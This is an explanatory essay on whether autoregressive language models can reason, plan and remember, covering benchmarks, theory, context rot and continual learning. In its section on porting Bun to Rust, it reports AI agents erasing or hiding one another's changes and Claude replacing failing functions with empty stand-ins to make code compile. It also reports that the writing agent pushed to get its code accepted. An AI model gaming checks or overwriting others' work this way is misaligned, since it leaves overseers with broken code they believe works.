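Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning at the same total number of tokens, so the models without reasoning could make more attempts. On MATH-500, a set of school competition problems, both kinds did about equally well. The reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024, further ahead on AIME 2025, and clearly better on medium-sized puzzles. Their advantage may grow with difficulty, or the older AIME problems may have leaked into the training data and helped both kinds of model. A leak is plausible because people found the 2025 problems easier than the 2024 ones. The comparison models had also been fine-tuned, so the results do not directly test what Yue and colleagues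 claimed about base models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that claim and argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

Pass@k with many attempts can also overstate the base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. A language model also gives almost any text some probability, so it can in principle produce almost any proof by chance. If training raises the probability of a correct chain of reasoning from one in a billion to one in two, calling the result "only better sampling" leaves out most of what has changed. The finding by Yue and colleagues is more worrying for problems that the trained model can no longer solve at all.

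The dispute matters less to LeCun's argument than it may seem. If reinforcement learning only brings out what the base model could already do, then the model learned to reason by predicting the next token. But reinforcement learning then couldn't go far beyond what pretraining provides, which supports his view that more of the same training will not be enough.

### Reasoning without writing tokens

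LeCun's remaining complaint is that tokens are the wrong medium for reasoning. In the shuffling example, the model performs 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations to write each letter, which a conventional program could do with a single lookup. Tokens also carry little information from one pass to the next. A choice among 100,000 tokens conveys at most 17 bits, while the 8,192 numbers inside the network at one position take up about 130,000 bits at 16 bits each.

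Latent-reasoning models avoid this bottleneck by computing for longer without producing tokens. A design by Hao and others, described by He and colleagues, feeds the network's internal vector (a list of numbers) back in as the next input in place of a token. Looped models, such as those by Geiping and others, run the same block of layers several times. If a network has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 eight times, each token passes through 180 layers, which takes 4.5 times the computation but adds no parameters. The 2N rule no longer holds, because each token uses the parameters in the loop eight times.

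A looped network updates every position at once, so it could in principle merge 1,000 shuffles in about ten rounds, while a written solution takes 1,000 steps. But a network with a fixed number of loops is still a shallow circuit, as He and colleagues stress, so the number of loops has to grow with the problem. Researchers are still working out how much the extra loops help, which is the subject of *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026).

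LeCun told Fridman that people plan what they will say before they put it into words, and that much of this thinking doesn't depend on the language they speak. He described a program that starts with an abstract representation of an answer, adjusts it step by step to improve its score, and only then turns it into text. Because the representation consists of continuous numbers, the program can calculate which small change would improve the score. If it searched over tokens instead, it would have to generate many candidates and compare them. Latent-reasoning models also work with abstract representations, but they have no such score and just run the network again.

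This comparison overlooks an advantage of tokens, which is that writing "C B D E A" records the state exactly. Small numerical errors therefore disappear at every step, whereas a vector that passes through the network 1,000 times can gradually drift. People also use paper for long calculations. A looped network can still be a language model that learns by predicting the next token, so reasoning in an abstract space does not by itself require the different kind of system LeCun proposes.

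## Planning ahead in a model that predicts one token at a time

LeCun's third premise is that a language model commits to one token after another without a plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics who make this complaint often conflate two claims. The first is that a system that generates its answer in order cannot plan the end before it writes the beginning. The second is that training a network to predict the next token of existing texts does not teach it to plan.

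The two claims imply different remedies. If a network has learned good probabilities and makes only occasional mistakes, a program that checks its output and backtracks can correct them. But if training never taught the network which step leads to the goal, the program would have to find a plan by trial and error, because the network's probabilities don't contain one.

### What the order of generation allows

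An energy-based model, the kind LeCun prefers, gives each complete answer one score, so it judges the end of an answer together with the beginning. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that such models correspond one to one with autoregressive models. LeCun's convention is that a lower score means a better fit. Blondel and colleagues reverse the sign, so a higher score R is better, and the probability of an answer y is

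p(y) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. An autoregressive model instead gives a score q to each possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities in the same way. The two models assign the same probability to every answer if

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

Here s is the text so far, y the next token and s + y the text with that token added. The immediate reward r is the part of the total score that the token earns by itself. V is the value of all continuations:

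V(s) = log Σⱼ exp(q(s, j))

with the sum running over every possible next token j. V is a little higher than the score of the best continuation, and more so if there are several good ones. At the last token nothing can follow, so q equals r.

In an invented example, a model must complete the line "His hunger was" to rhyme with "grab it", and the line has only four possible endings, each three tokens long.

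| Ending | Rewards of the three tokens | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| like a rabbit | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 76% |
| like a wolf | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4% |
| so very strong | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 10% |
| so very great | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 10% |

The calculation works backwards from the endings. After "like a", the value of the continuations is log(e³ + e⁰), or 3.05. The word "a" has no alternative and a reward of 0, so "like" scores 0 + 3.05. After "so very", the value is log(e⁰ + e⁰), or 0.69, so "so" scores 1 + 0.69. The model would choose "like" 27% of the time based on immediate rewards alone, but 80% of the time with the values included. That 80% is the combined probability of the two endings that begin with "like". The rhyme therefore influences a choice made two tokens earlier, although the model still produces one token at a time.

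Logically, this refutes the claim about generation. Blondel and colleagues also show that autoregressive and energy-based models reach the same lowest possible loss on the same data. They confirmed this with models small enough for a computer to add up the scores of all possible answers. The result also applies to reinforcement learning, where the ideal solution to the usual training objective is an energy-based model. Developers who train a language model this way are therefore approximating an energy-based model with an autoregressive one.

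But the proof treats q as a table with a separate entry for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, far too many for anyone to fill in the table by working backwards through them. Training avoids this calculation, since a network that fitted the data perfectly would have the right values built in. The theorem doesn't establish whether training finds such a network.

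It also leaves open whether one forward pass can compute V. Blondel and colleagues cite a theorem that a transformer can approximate the required function to any desired accuracy, but its internal vectors may have to grow with the vocabulary. In a difficult puzzle, the value of the first move depends on whether a solution follows from it, so computing that value can be as hard as solving the puzzle, and a single pass has limited depth. An energy-based model doesn't have to compute this value because it only scores finished answers. The hard computation is instead left to the procedure that searches for an answer with a high score.

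### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested the claim about training with a puzzle that looks trivial. Several paths of equal length lead away from a start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path. With two short paths, a problem might look like this:

- Connections: 12→58, 7→44, 90→3, 7→31, 44→90, 31→12
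- Start: 7
- Goal: 3
- Answer: 7, 44, 90, 3

The path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, because only 90 leads to 3, only 44 leads to 90, and only 7 leads to 44. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must choose between 31 and 44 before it has written anything that would help it decide.

During training, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. To predict 90, it is given 7 and 44 and only has to find the connection that starts with 44. This lookup works for every node after the branch without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

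Once the network has learned the lookup, only predicting the node after the start can still teach it to plan, and this provides very little guidance. The network predicts that node reliably only if it gets every backward step right, and a method with one wrong step does no better than guessing. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations, and the loss does not show which are nearly correct.

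Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 examples for each shape of graph: a small transformer, GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks did about as well as guessing, choosing the right path roughly 49% of the time with two paths, 20% with five and 10% with ten. When the researchers supplied a random node after the start, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct node, a small transformer was almost perfect even on paths of length 40. The networks failed at the first branch but made very few mistakes after it, so their failure differs from the gradual decay in LeCun's formula.

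The researchers then changed the training objective so that the lookup no longer worked. In what they call teacherless training, dummy tokens replace the correct earlier nodes, and the network has to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large then solved about 98% or more of the new problems on four of six graph shapes. It learned the last nodes first, which would be expected if it was working backwards from the goal. It solved none of the problems on the other two shapes, which had 20 paths or paths of length 20. The networks without pretraining failed in almost every case.

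Ordinary next-token training worked better when the network had to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the start, with nearly perfect results for almost every network and shape. Next-token training can therefore teach this task if the text presents the steps in a helpful order.

Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, fixed the problem in a similar way by editing the training data. They kept the architecture and almost the same loss, but copied a later stretch of the path to just before the branch and put it between two markers. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 short paths, accuracy rose from 50%, 20% and 5% to 100%, even when the model wrote its answer normally, without a hint. On a graph with two paths of length 10, the model still guessed when it answered this way, but it got 91% right when it first wrote a later part of the path as its own subgoal.

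Writing a subgoal first is a short chain of thought, and a reasoning model could likewise trace the path backwards before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that writing steps before an answer can make such tasks learnable; their negative result concerns a network that has to answer immediately. They did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text. They conjecture that it would appear in stories, where a twist often depends on a backstory revealed later. A model could learn to explain a twist from the text before it without learning to prepare one.

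Blondel and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. A model that looks ahead achieves the lowest loss under teacher forcing, so they blame the difficulty of reaching that minimum. They interpret *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) as support. I think the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because an objective with an ideal minimum is of little use to a developer whose training never reaches it.

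Researchers are still trying to change the training objective. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues have a network do several steps of latent reasoning before it outputs a token, and they train those steps to match the tokens that follow. They report large gains over standard models on mazes and Sudoku.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Poetry also requires a writer to choose a later word before the earlier ones, and in this case a model trained mainly on ordinary text does look ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

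The researchers examined the network for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. To test whether these features influenced the text, the researchers suppressed them. The model then changed the wording in the middle of the line to lead up to "habit".

In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, researchers artificially activated the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One poem about moonlight had continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" activated, the line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

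The Decoder took the result as a sign of deliberate planning. The interventions show that a word the model has yet to write can shape the words before it, but the plan covers a single line, and the experiment gives no evidence that the model compares several complete lines and picks the best. Bachmann and Nagarajan made a similar point about earlier work that recovered future tokens from a network's internal layers, noting that the model may be heading for a particular word even if that word is a poor choice.

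The contrast with the star graph may come from the training signal. A network with only a rough idea of the rhyme can predict some words in the line better, so it improves gradually, whereas a half-correct method for the star graph does not improve its predictions. This explanation is a guess that neither experiment tests.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Formal planning problems are a much harder test, and a computer can check every answer. Each problem has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, with the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. One example is Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues also used. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built the benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) around problems like these and found that even GPT-4 did badly on most of the Blocksworld tests.

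The group disguised the problems to test whether models were reasoning about the rules or relying on familiar words. An example prompt in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) replaces picking up a block with an action called "Attack", which requires "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony" and results in "Pain". The logic is unchanged, so the disguised version is no harder for a conventional planner.

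*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 600 problems in each version, with three to five blocks per problem. The best model without reasoning training solved 63% of the plain problems, and no such model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 37%. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every problem, taking about an eighth of a second each.

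The improvement was limited. o1-preview solved 24% of the 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 moves. When given 100 problems with no solution, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable, but for 54 others it wrote out a full plan that could not work. It also cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o.

### Critics outside the model

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and his colleagues propose using the model to suggest candidate plans and external critics to test them. The program sends the critics' objections back to the model for another attempt. Some critics enforce hard constraints, such as whether an action is possible, and others judge style or preference. The model can also translate a problem into formal language or help an expert describe the available actions.

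If the critics for the hard constraints are reliable, every plan the system accepts satisfies those constraints. The system may still fail to find a plan, so the quality of the model's suggestions matters. Valmeekam and colleagues ran o1-preview in such a loop for at most ten rounds.

| Task | o1-preview alone | With external critics |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more moves | 24% | 98% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 13% | 44% |
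| Colouring graphs with 20 nodes | 64% | 94% |
| Planning a journey | 10% | 65% |
| Planning a trip to ten cities | 4% | 16% |

The loop sometimes makes a cheap model competitive. In calendar scheduling, GPT-4o mini with critics reached 97% for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70. Somebody has to supply the critics, but *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics that were usable after small corrections.

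Kambhampati and his colleagues accept part of LeCun's case, since they deny that the model can plan or verify by itself. But their proposal still uses an autoregressive model to generate every candidate plan. Like other methods based on verifiers, it also needs constraints that someone can write down and test.

### Against classical planners

In July 2025 the sceptics still had good evidence. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine models with the conventional planner Fast Downward and found that none planned robustly and that they had particular trouble with problems that involve coordinating resources. Later models did much better. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some Blocksworld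 problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model got one attempt without tools, and a program checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core.

| System | Plain problems solved | Disguised problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
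| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than either of them when the problems kept their original names, and nearly as many as Scorpion Maidu when random strings replaced all the names. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random strings, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer problems in them than it did with the original names, so memory of familiar problems can't explain most of its success.

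The total somewhat overstates the model's planning ability. Its lead depends on two domains with repetitive plans, one about making sandwiches for children and one about collecting spanners. Without these, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead by 181 to 156. On Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless move may be impossible to undo. In Blocksworld, by contrast, the model often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks, a strategy that always works and needs no search.

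Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success. They note that classical planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan and typically take seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 requires over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps, and several models produced plans of more than 200, so the broad claim that autoregressive models can't plan is no longer tenable. These tests don't rule out a narrower version of the claim, because the prompt lists every action with its exact conditions and effects. The model has to work out a sequence, but it doesn't have to discover what its actions would do. LeCun wants a system that predicts those effects with a learned world model and chooses its actions by optimisation. Tests with the rules written out provide little evidence about whether a language model could do the same.

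## Missing long-term memory, and tools and external stores as a remedy

LeCun's fourth premise is that language models lack lasting memory. This is true of the network itself, which is unchanged when a session ends. The dispute is over whether other parts of a system can make up for this lack.

### Where a language model holds information

A language model can use information from its weights, its context window and, if developers connect one, an external store such as a folder of files or a database.

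Training sets a model's weights, and every user gets the same ones. The weights contain grammar, general knowledge and skills such as programming, all available at every token without a search. But nobody can easily look up a single fact in them or reliably change one, and they contain no information about events after training.

The context window holds the text of the current session. For each token, every layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which attention uses to find and read that token later. The model can use the text immediately and quote it exactly, but the cache that stores these vectors takes up a lot of fast memory. A network with 80 layers, and keys and values of 8,192 numbers each, stores 2 × 80 × 8,192 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, that is 2.6 megabytes per token, or 2.6 terabytes for a million tokens. Many designs cut this about eightfold by sharing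 keys and values between parts of a layer.

An external store can hold as much as a disk can, and it persists between sessions. People can also read and correct it. However, the network can use stored information only when it is in the context window, so a program must first copy the relevant part there.

Suppose a model spends an afternoon discovering that a company's server rejects dates before 1970. When the session closes, the software discards the text and the cache. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty context window, so the model has to discover the problem again unless it or someone else wrote the answer down. Chat products that remember a user's preferences typically save notes and paste them into later prompts.

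### What happens as the window fills

Context windows grew from 4,096 tokens in 2022 to a million in early 2024, according to *Context rot* (Lee, 2025). Google was the first to offer a million, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did by March 2026 (*Long Context Benchmarks*, 2026). Lee quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that nothing prevents a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. With a window that large, a developer could keep the model from forgetting by never ending the session.

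Lee doubts that this will work, partly because a session with ten times as many tokens requires attention to make about a hundred times as many comparisons. The delay that users notice does not always grow that steeply. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the wait for the first token of a reply rose faster than the length of the context in two GPT-5.6 models, but nearly in proportion to it in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Lee also objects that models make poor use of the context windows they already have.

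The best-known evidence for this is *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models by Chroma, which makes retrieval software and so has some stake in the result. It extends the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long text and ask about it. Chroma kept the question and the needle the same while testing eight text lengths and 11 needle positions. In one case, the models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, which was to write every week.

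Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was less like the question's. The needle's position made no notable difference. Adding one distractor, such as a similar sentence about a professor's advice, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. With distractors present, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, and the study does not explain why.

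Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about a user's past conversations. Each model answered once with a history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning improved both scores but didn't close the gap. In another test, the models had to copy a text of up to 10,000 words, all identical except one. They made more errors as the text got longer, and at 5,000 words Qwen3-8B stopped copying and produced unrelated text about needing to chill out and maybe going to the beach.

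Accuracy falls more steeply with prompt length when the questions are harder. Lee describes a test by researchers at Adobe in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. When the prompt grew from a short one to 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o dropped from 99% to 70% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 88% to 30%. A larger comparison, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), found a median drop of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though one model lost nothing.

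### Length or competition

Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to length itself. The five models tested lost between 13.9% and 85% of their performance on longer inputs, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. Accuracy still fell in an experiment that hid the added text from attention, leaving only the gap in position numbers.

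Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames the content of the added text. Attention divides a fixed total among all positions. If the evidence has the score s* and every other position j has the score sⱼ, the share that goes to the evidence is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

In a hypothetical example where the evidence has a score s* of 12, it receives 84% of the attention when surrounded by 30,000 unrelated tokens that score 0. If one competing statement also scores 12, the evidence receives 50%, even with no other text. With five such statements, it receives 17%.

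Liu placed sentences like "The secret code of the river is 4821" among either neutral text or similar sentences. With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time at up to 32,000 tokens. With similar sentences in the same positions, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%, mostly because of sentences that gave another code for the same river. This also changes the interpretation of the experiment on hidden text by Du and colleagues, because hiding text lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. The drop apparently came from the gap in positions, since such gaps never occur in training.

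Liu tested retrieval in small models, with at most 3 billion parameters, and found that input length can still hurt performance on other tasks. Adding only blank space lowered one model's score on exam questions from 59% to 36%. If competition is the main cause in larger models too, selecting what goes into the context window can prevent much of the loss without a new architecture.

Models have quickly become better at finding things in long texts. In one demanding test, a conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens in early 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, scored 96.3% on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 512,000 to a million tokens, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

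An agent must also keep working while its context window fills with its own failures. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on searches for hard-to-find answers. Long before their windows were full, the agents tended to give up or offer a wrong answer while admitting doubt. Qwen3.5 ended 53.4% of its attempts in one of these ways on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, and telling it to keep searching only lowered the rate to 53.0%. Among attempts of similar length, those with more fruitless searching were generally more likely to end this way.

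### Retrieval, summaries, notes and code

Retrieval software cuts documents into passages and uses a small network to turn each one into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It does the same with the question, and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors a and b:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The search puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt. Chroma's 300-token prompts show how much a perfect search would help, but a real search scores passages by their resemblance to the question. For the question about the classmate's advice, the sentence about the professor would score almost as high as the right one. If Liu's result holds generally, similar but wrong passages do most of the harm, and retrieval keeps them while removing unrelated text that does little harm. A store with both an old and a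 new address for the same person has this problem unless somebody dates the entries or deletes the old one.

Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of shrinking the context taken up by an agent's own history. The table shows the BrowseComp results for five of these, with the full history as a baseline. Tool calls are the agent's searches, page visits and similar actions.

| What the agent keeps | Qwen3.5: correct | Tool calls | GLM-4.7: correct | Tool calls |
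|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 35.0% | 21.7 | 33.8% | 27.7 |
| A summary, whenever the context reaches 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 49.0% | 62.8 |
| Only the latest tool result, after the same limit | 44.6% | 40.8 | 46.0% | 46.3 |
| Tool results from the last three turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 42.0% | 50.3 |
| The last three turns, plus summaries | 48.2% | 46.8 | 44.6% | 50.1 |
| Short reports from sub-agents | 54.0% | 57.4 | 44.0% | 65.8 |

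A sub-agent is a second run of the model, with its own empty context window, that does one part of the task and returns only the result. All seven methods did better on BrowseComp than keeping the full history, though the gains were much smaller on an easier benchmark. Part of the improvement comes from longer searches, because an agent keeps searching when its context contains fewer failures. When Qwen3.5 used summaries, 38% of its attempts reached the 100-turn limit without an answer, compared with none when it kept the full history.

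A summary can also leave out a detail that matters later. An agent that writes notes to a file loses less, because it can reread them. OpenAI's earlier models relied on summaries when working in Codex, its coding agent. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve earlier context. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Opper, a company that resells access to models, describes this as keeping notes from one context window to the next.

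A language model that can run code doesn't have to do exact calculations itself. *PAL* (2022), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, tested OpenAI's Codex model of that time on school word problems, then replaced the numbers with much larger ones. When the model calculated in written steps, its accuracy fell from 66% to less than 25%. When it wrote a short program for the computer to run, accuracy fell only from 72% to about 61%. The program's variables held the intermediate results, so the model didn't have to track them. A program can also be saved and reused later, which makes it a kind of memory for procedures.

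### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program for running, testing and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how he had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Sumner now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so in describing Claude he is describing his employer's product.

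The Zig code had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. At ten tokens per line, that is about five times what fits in a million-token context window. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and none could fit the whole project in its context, so Sumner had them share the information they needed through files. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the result into a guide called PORTING.md. Other agents compiled LIFETIMES.tsv, a table listing how long the program needs each piece of memory. Zig leaves the release of memory largely to the programmer, and mistakes in releasing it had caused many of Bun's crashes.

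One file, which starts other programs, shows how information moved between agents:

1. An agent reads the Zig original and the porting plan.
2. It writes the Rust version. The code compiles and looks plausible.
3. The system drops that agent's reasoning. A reviewing agent with a fresh window receives only the new code and an instruction to assume that it is wrong.
4. The reviewer finds that the code asks a library to close a data channel later but releases the channel's memory immediately. The library would then use memory that no longer belongs to it and release it a second time.
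5. A one-line fix keeps the memory in place until the library has finished. The note saved with the change records the reason, so a later reader can recover it.

Dropping the reasoning was deliberate, because Sumner found that the agent that wrote the code tended to try to get it accepted, and a reviewer that started afresh was more useful. Files also recorded the remaining work. When the first complete translation produced about 16,000 compiler errors, a program saved them in lists that the agents then worked through.

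Sumner supervised for most of the 11 days and changed the procedure when it failed. Within two minutes of the first full run, agents were using commands that hid or erased one another's changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and Claude stopped using the stand-ins within a few hours.

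The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, or 113 for every token they wrote. Most of what they read came from the cache. An agent that stores its knowledge in text must keep rereading it. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it.

Bun's test suite, which makes about a million checks, passed with no tests removed. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. In one, a line of Rust looked the same as the Zig original, but the compiler removed it from the released program, along with a step the program needed. In July, Willison (2026) confirmed that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already contained the Rust version.

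In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks how tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code could justify a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley is openly hostile to Sumner, but the question is fair. Sumner answers in part that agents reviewed every line and that he read a lot of the code himself. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz thinks others could do the same if they have an engineer who knows the code very well, a very strong test suite and a large budget.

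The port is good evidence that files can substitute for long-term memory on a project too large for any context window. It is weaker evidence about work with no original to copy and no tests to pass, where an agent must also work out what is worth writing down.

### Why notes are not the same as learning

The port did not change Claude's weights. An engineer who had spent a year on it would have become better at Rust in ways she could not fully write down, such as sensing that a function looks wrong before knowing why. Text can define a new concept, but the network has to interpret the definition with whatever it learned in training. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes a similar objection and wants systems that learn from their own experience.

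After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still got better over several days at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he did not remember practising. An agent that keeps notes has nearly the opposite impairment, because it can record that it practised but its network does not improve.

Some skills can be conveyed in text. Models often do a new task better after reading a few worked examples, so notes containing such examples can pass on part of a skill while they remain in the context window. Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, saved the programs it wrote for tasks such as making tools and later combined them. It collected about three times as many kinds of items as earlier agents. Saving programs works only for procedures that someone can write as code, which excludes much of what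 people mean by judgement.

### Changing the weights during use

Developers could let a model keep training as it works, which is known as continual learning. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to damage old knowledge. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add 1 to other numbers, then to add 2. It lost the first set of sums while learning the second.

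A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why training on a new example can make a network forget an old one. With both weights at 1, the network has learned to give 2 for the input (1, 1). It then has to learn to give 3 for (1, 0). Because x₂ is zero in this example, training changes only w₁, which rises to 3, and the output for (1, 1) becomes 4. The weights 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training finds them only if it includes the old example along with the new one.

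Large models have the same problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), researchers at Meta and Berkeley taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, but by 11% when the researchers updated only the few memory entries most specific to the new facts. Training a model while it is in use also raises practical problems, since developers would have to keep one customer's secrets out of another's answers and repeat their safety tests as the weights changed.

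Test-time training avoids lasting damage by changing the model only temporarily. In 2024, researchers at MIT applied it to ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. For each puzzle, they trained a small add-on to the network on variations of the examples, then used it to answer the puzzle. This raised accuracy as much as sixfold, but they discarded the add-on after each puzzle, so the model retained nothing for the next one.

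Google's Titans, which the company's researchers presented at the end of 2024, builds such changes into the architecture. One part of the network is a memory M that trains itself as text comes in. For each token the model computes a key k and a value v, and measures how badly the memory predicts one from the other:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

It then updates the memory by

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ and Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

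The gradient ∇ℓ is large when a token is unexpected, so surprising information changes the memory most. The factor η carries some of that surprise over to the next tokens, θ sets the size of the change, and α makes old content fade. For example, a memory M might be a single number that starts at 0 and has to learn that the key 1 goes with the value 2. With θ at ¼ and the other factors at zero, M rises to 1 after the first exposure to the pair, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third. The researchers reported good retrieval from more than two million tokens. But this memory is normally specific to one text, so it acts more like a compressed context window than like lasting knowledge.

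Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) goes further by treating a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Some parts change with almost every token and others only after long stretches of text, so the slow parts can preserve what the fast parts would overwrite. Its experimental model, Hope, extends Titans and outperformed standard transformers in tests at about a billion parameters, a tiny size by current standards.

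*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tries to move knowledge from the context into the weights, which note-taking does not do. The model, given a worked demonstration in its prompt, serves as the teacher for the same model without the demonstration. Because the student trains on its own answers, its weights change less. It learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, and forgot much less than with ordinary fine-tuning. This is still far from learning through months of unsupervised work, since there were only a few skills and researchers chose them.

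Titans, Hope and the self-distilled model all generate text one token at a time. Freezing the weights is therefore a choice about how to train and run a model, and abandoning autoregression would not by itself give a model lasting memory.

### Patch or part of the system

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything important in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, consults it easily and trusts its contents. By this standard, an agent's files can be part of the agent. People still consider an engineer intelligent when she uses a compiler and looks things up.

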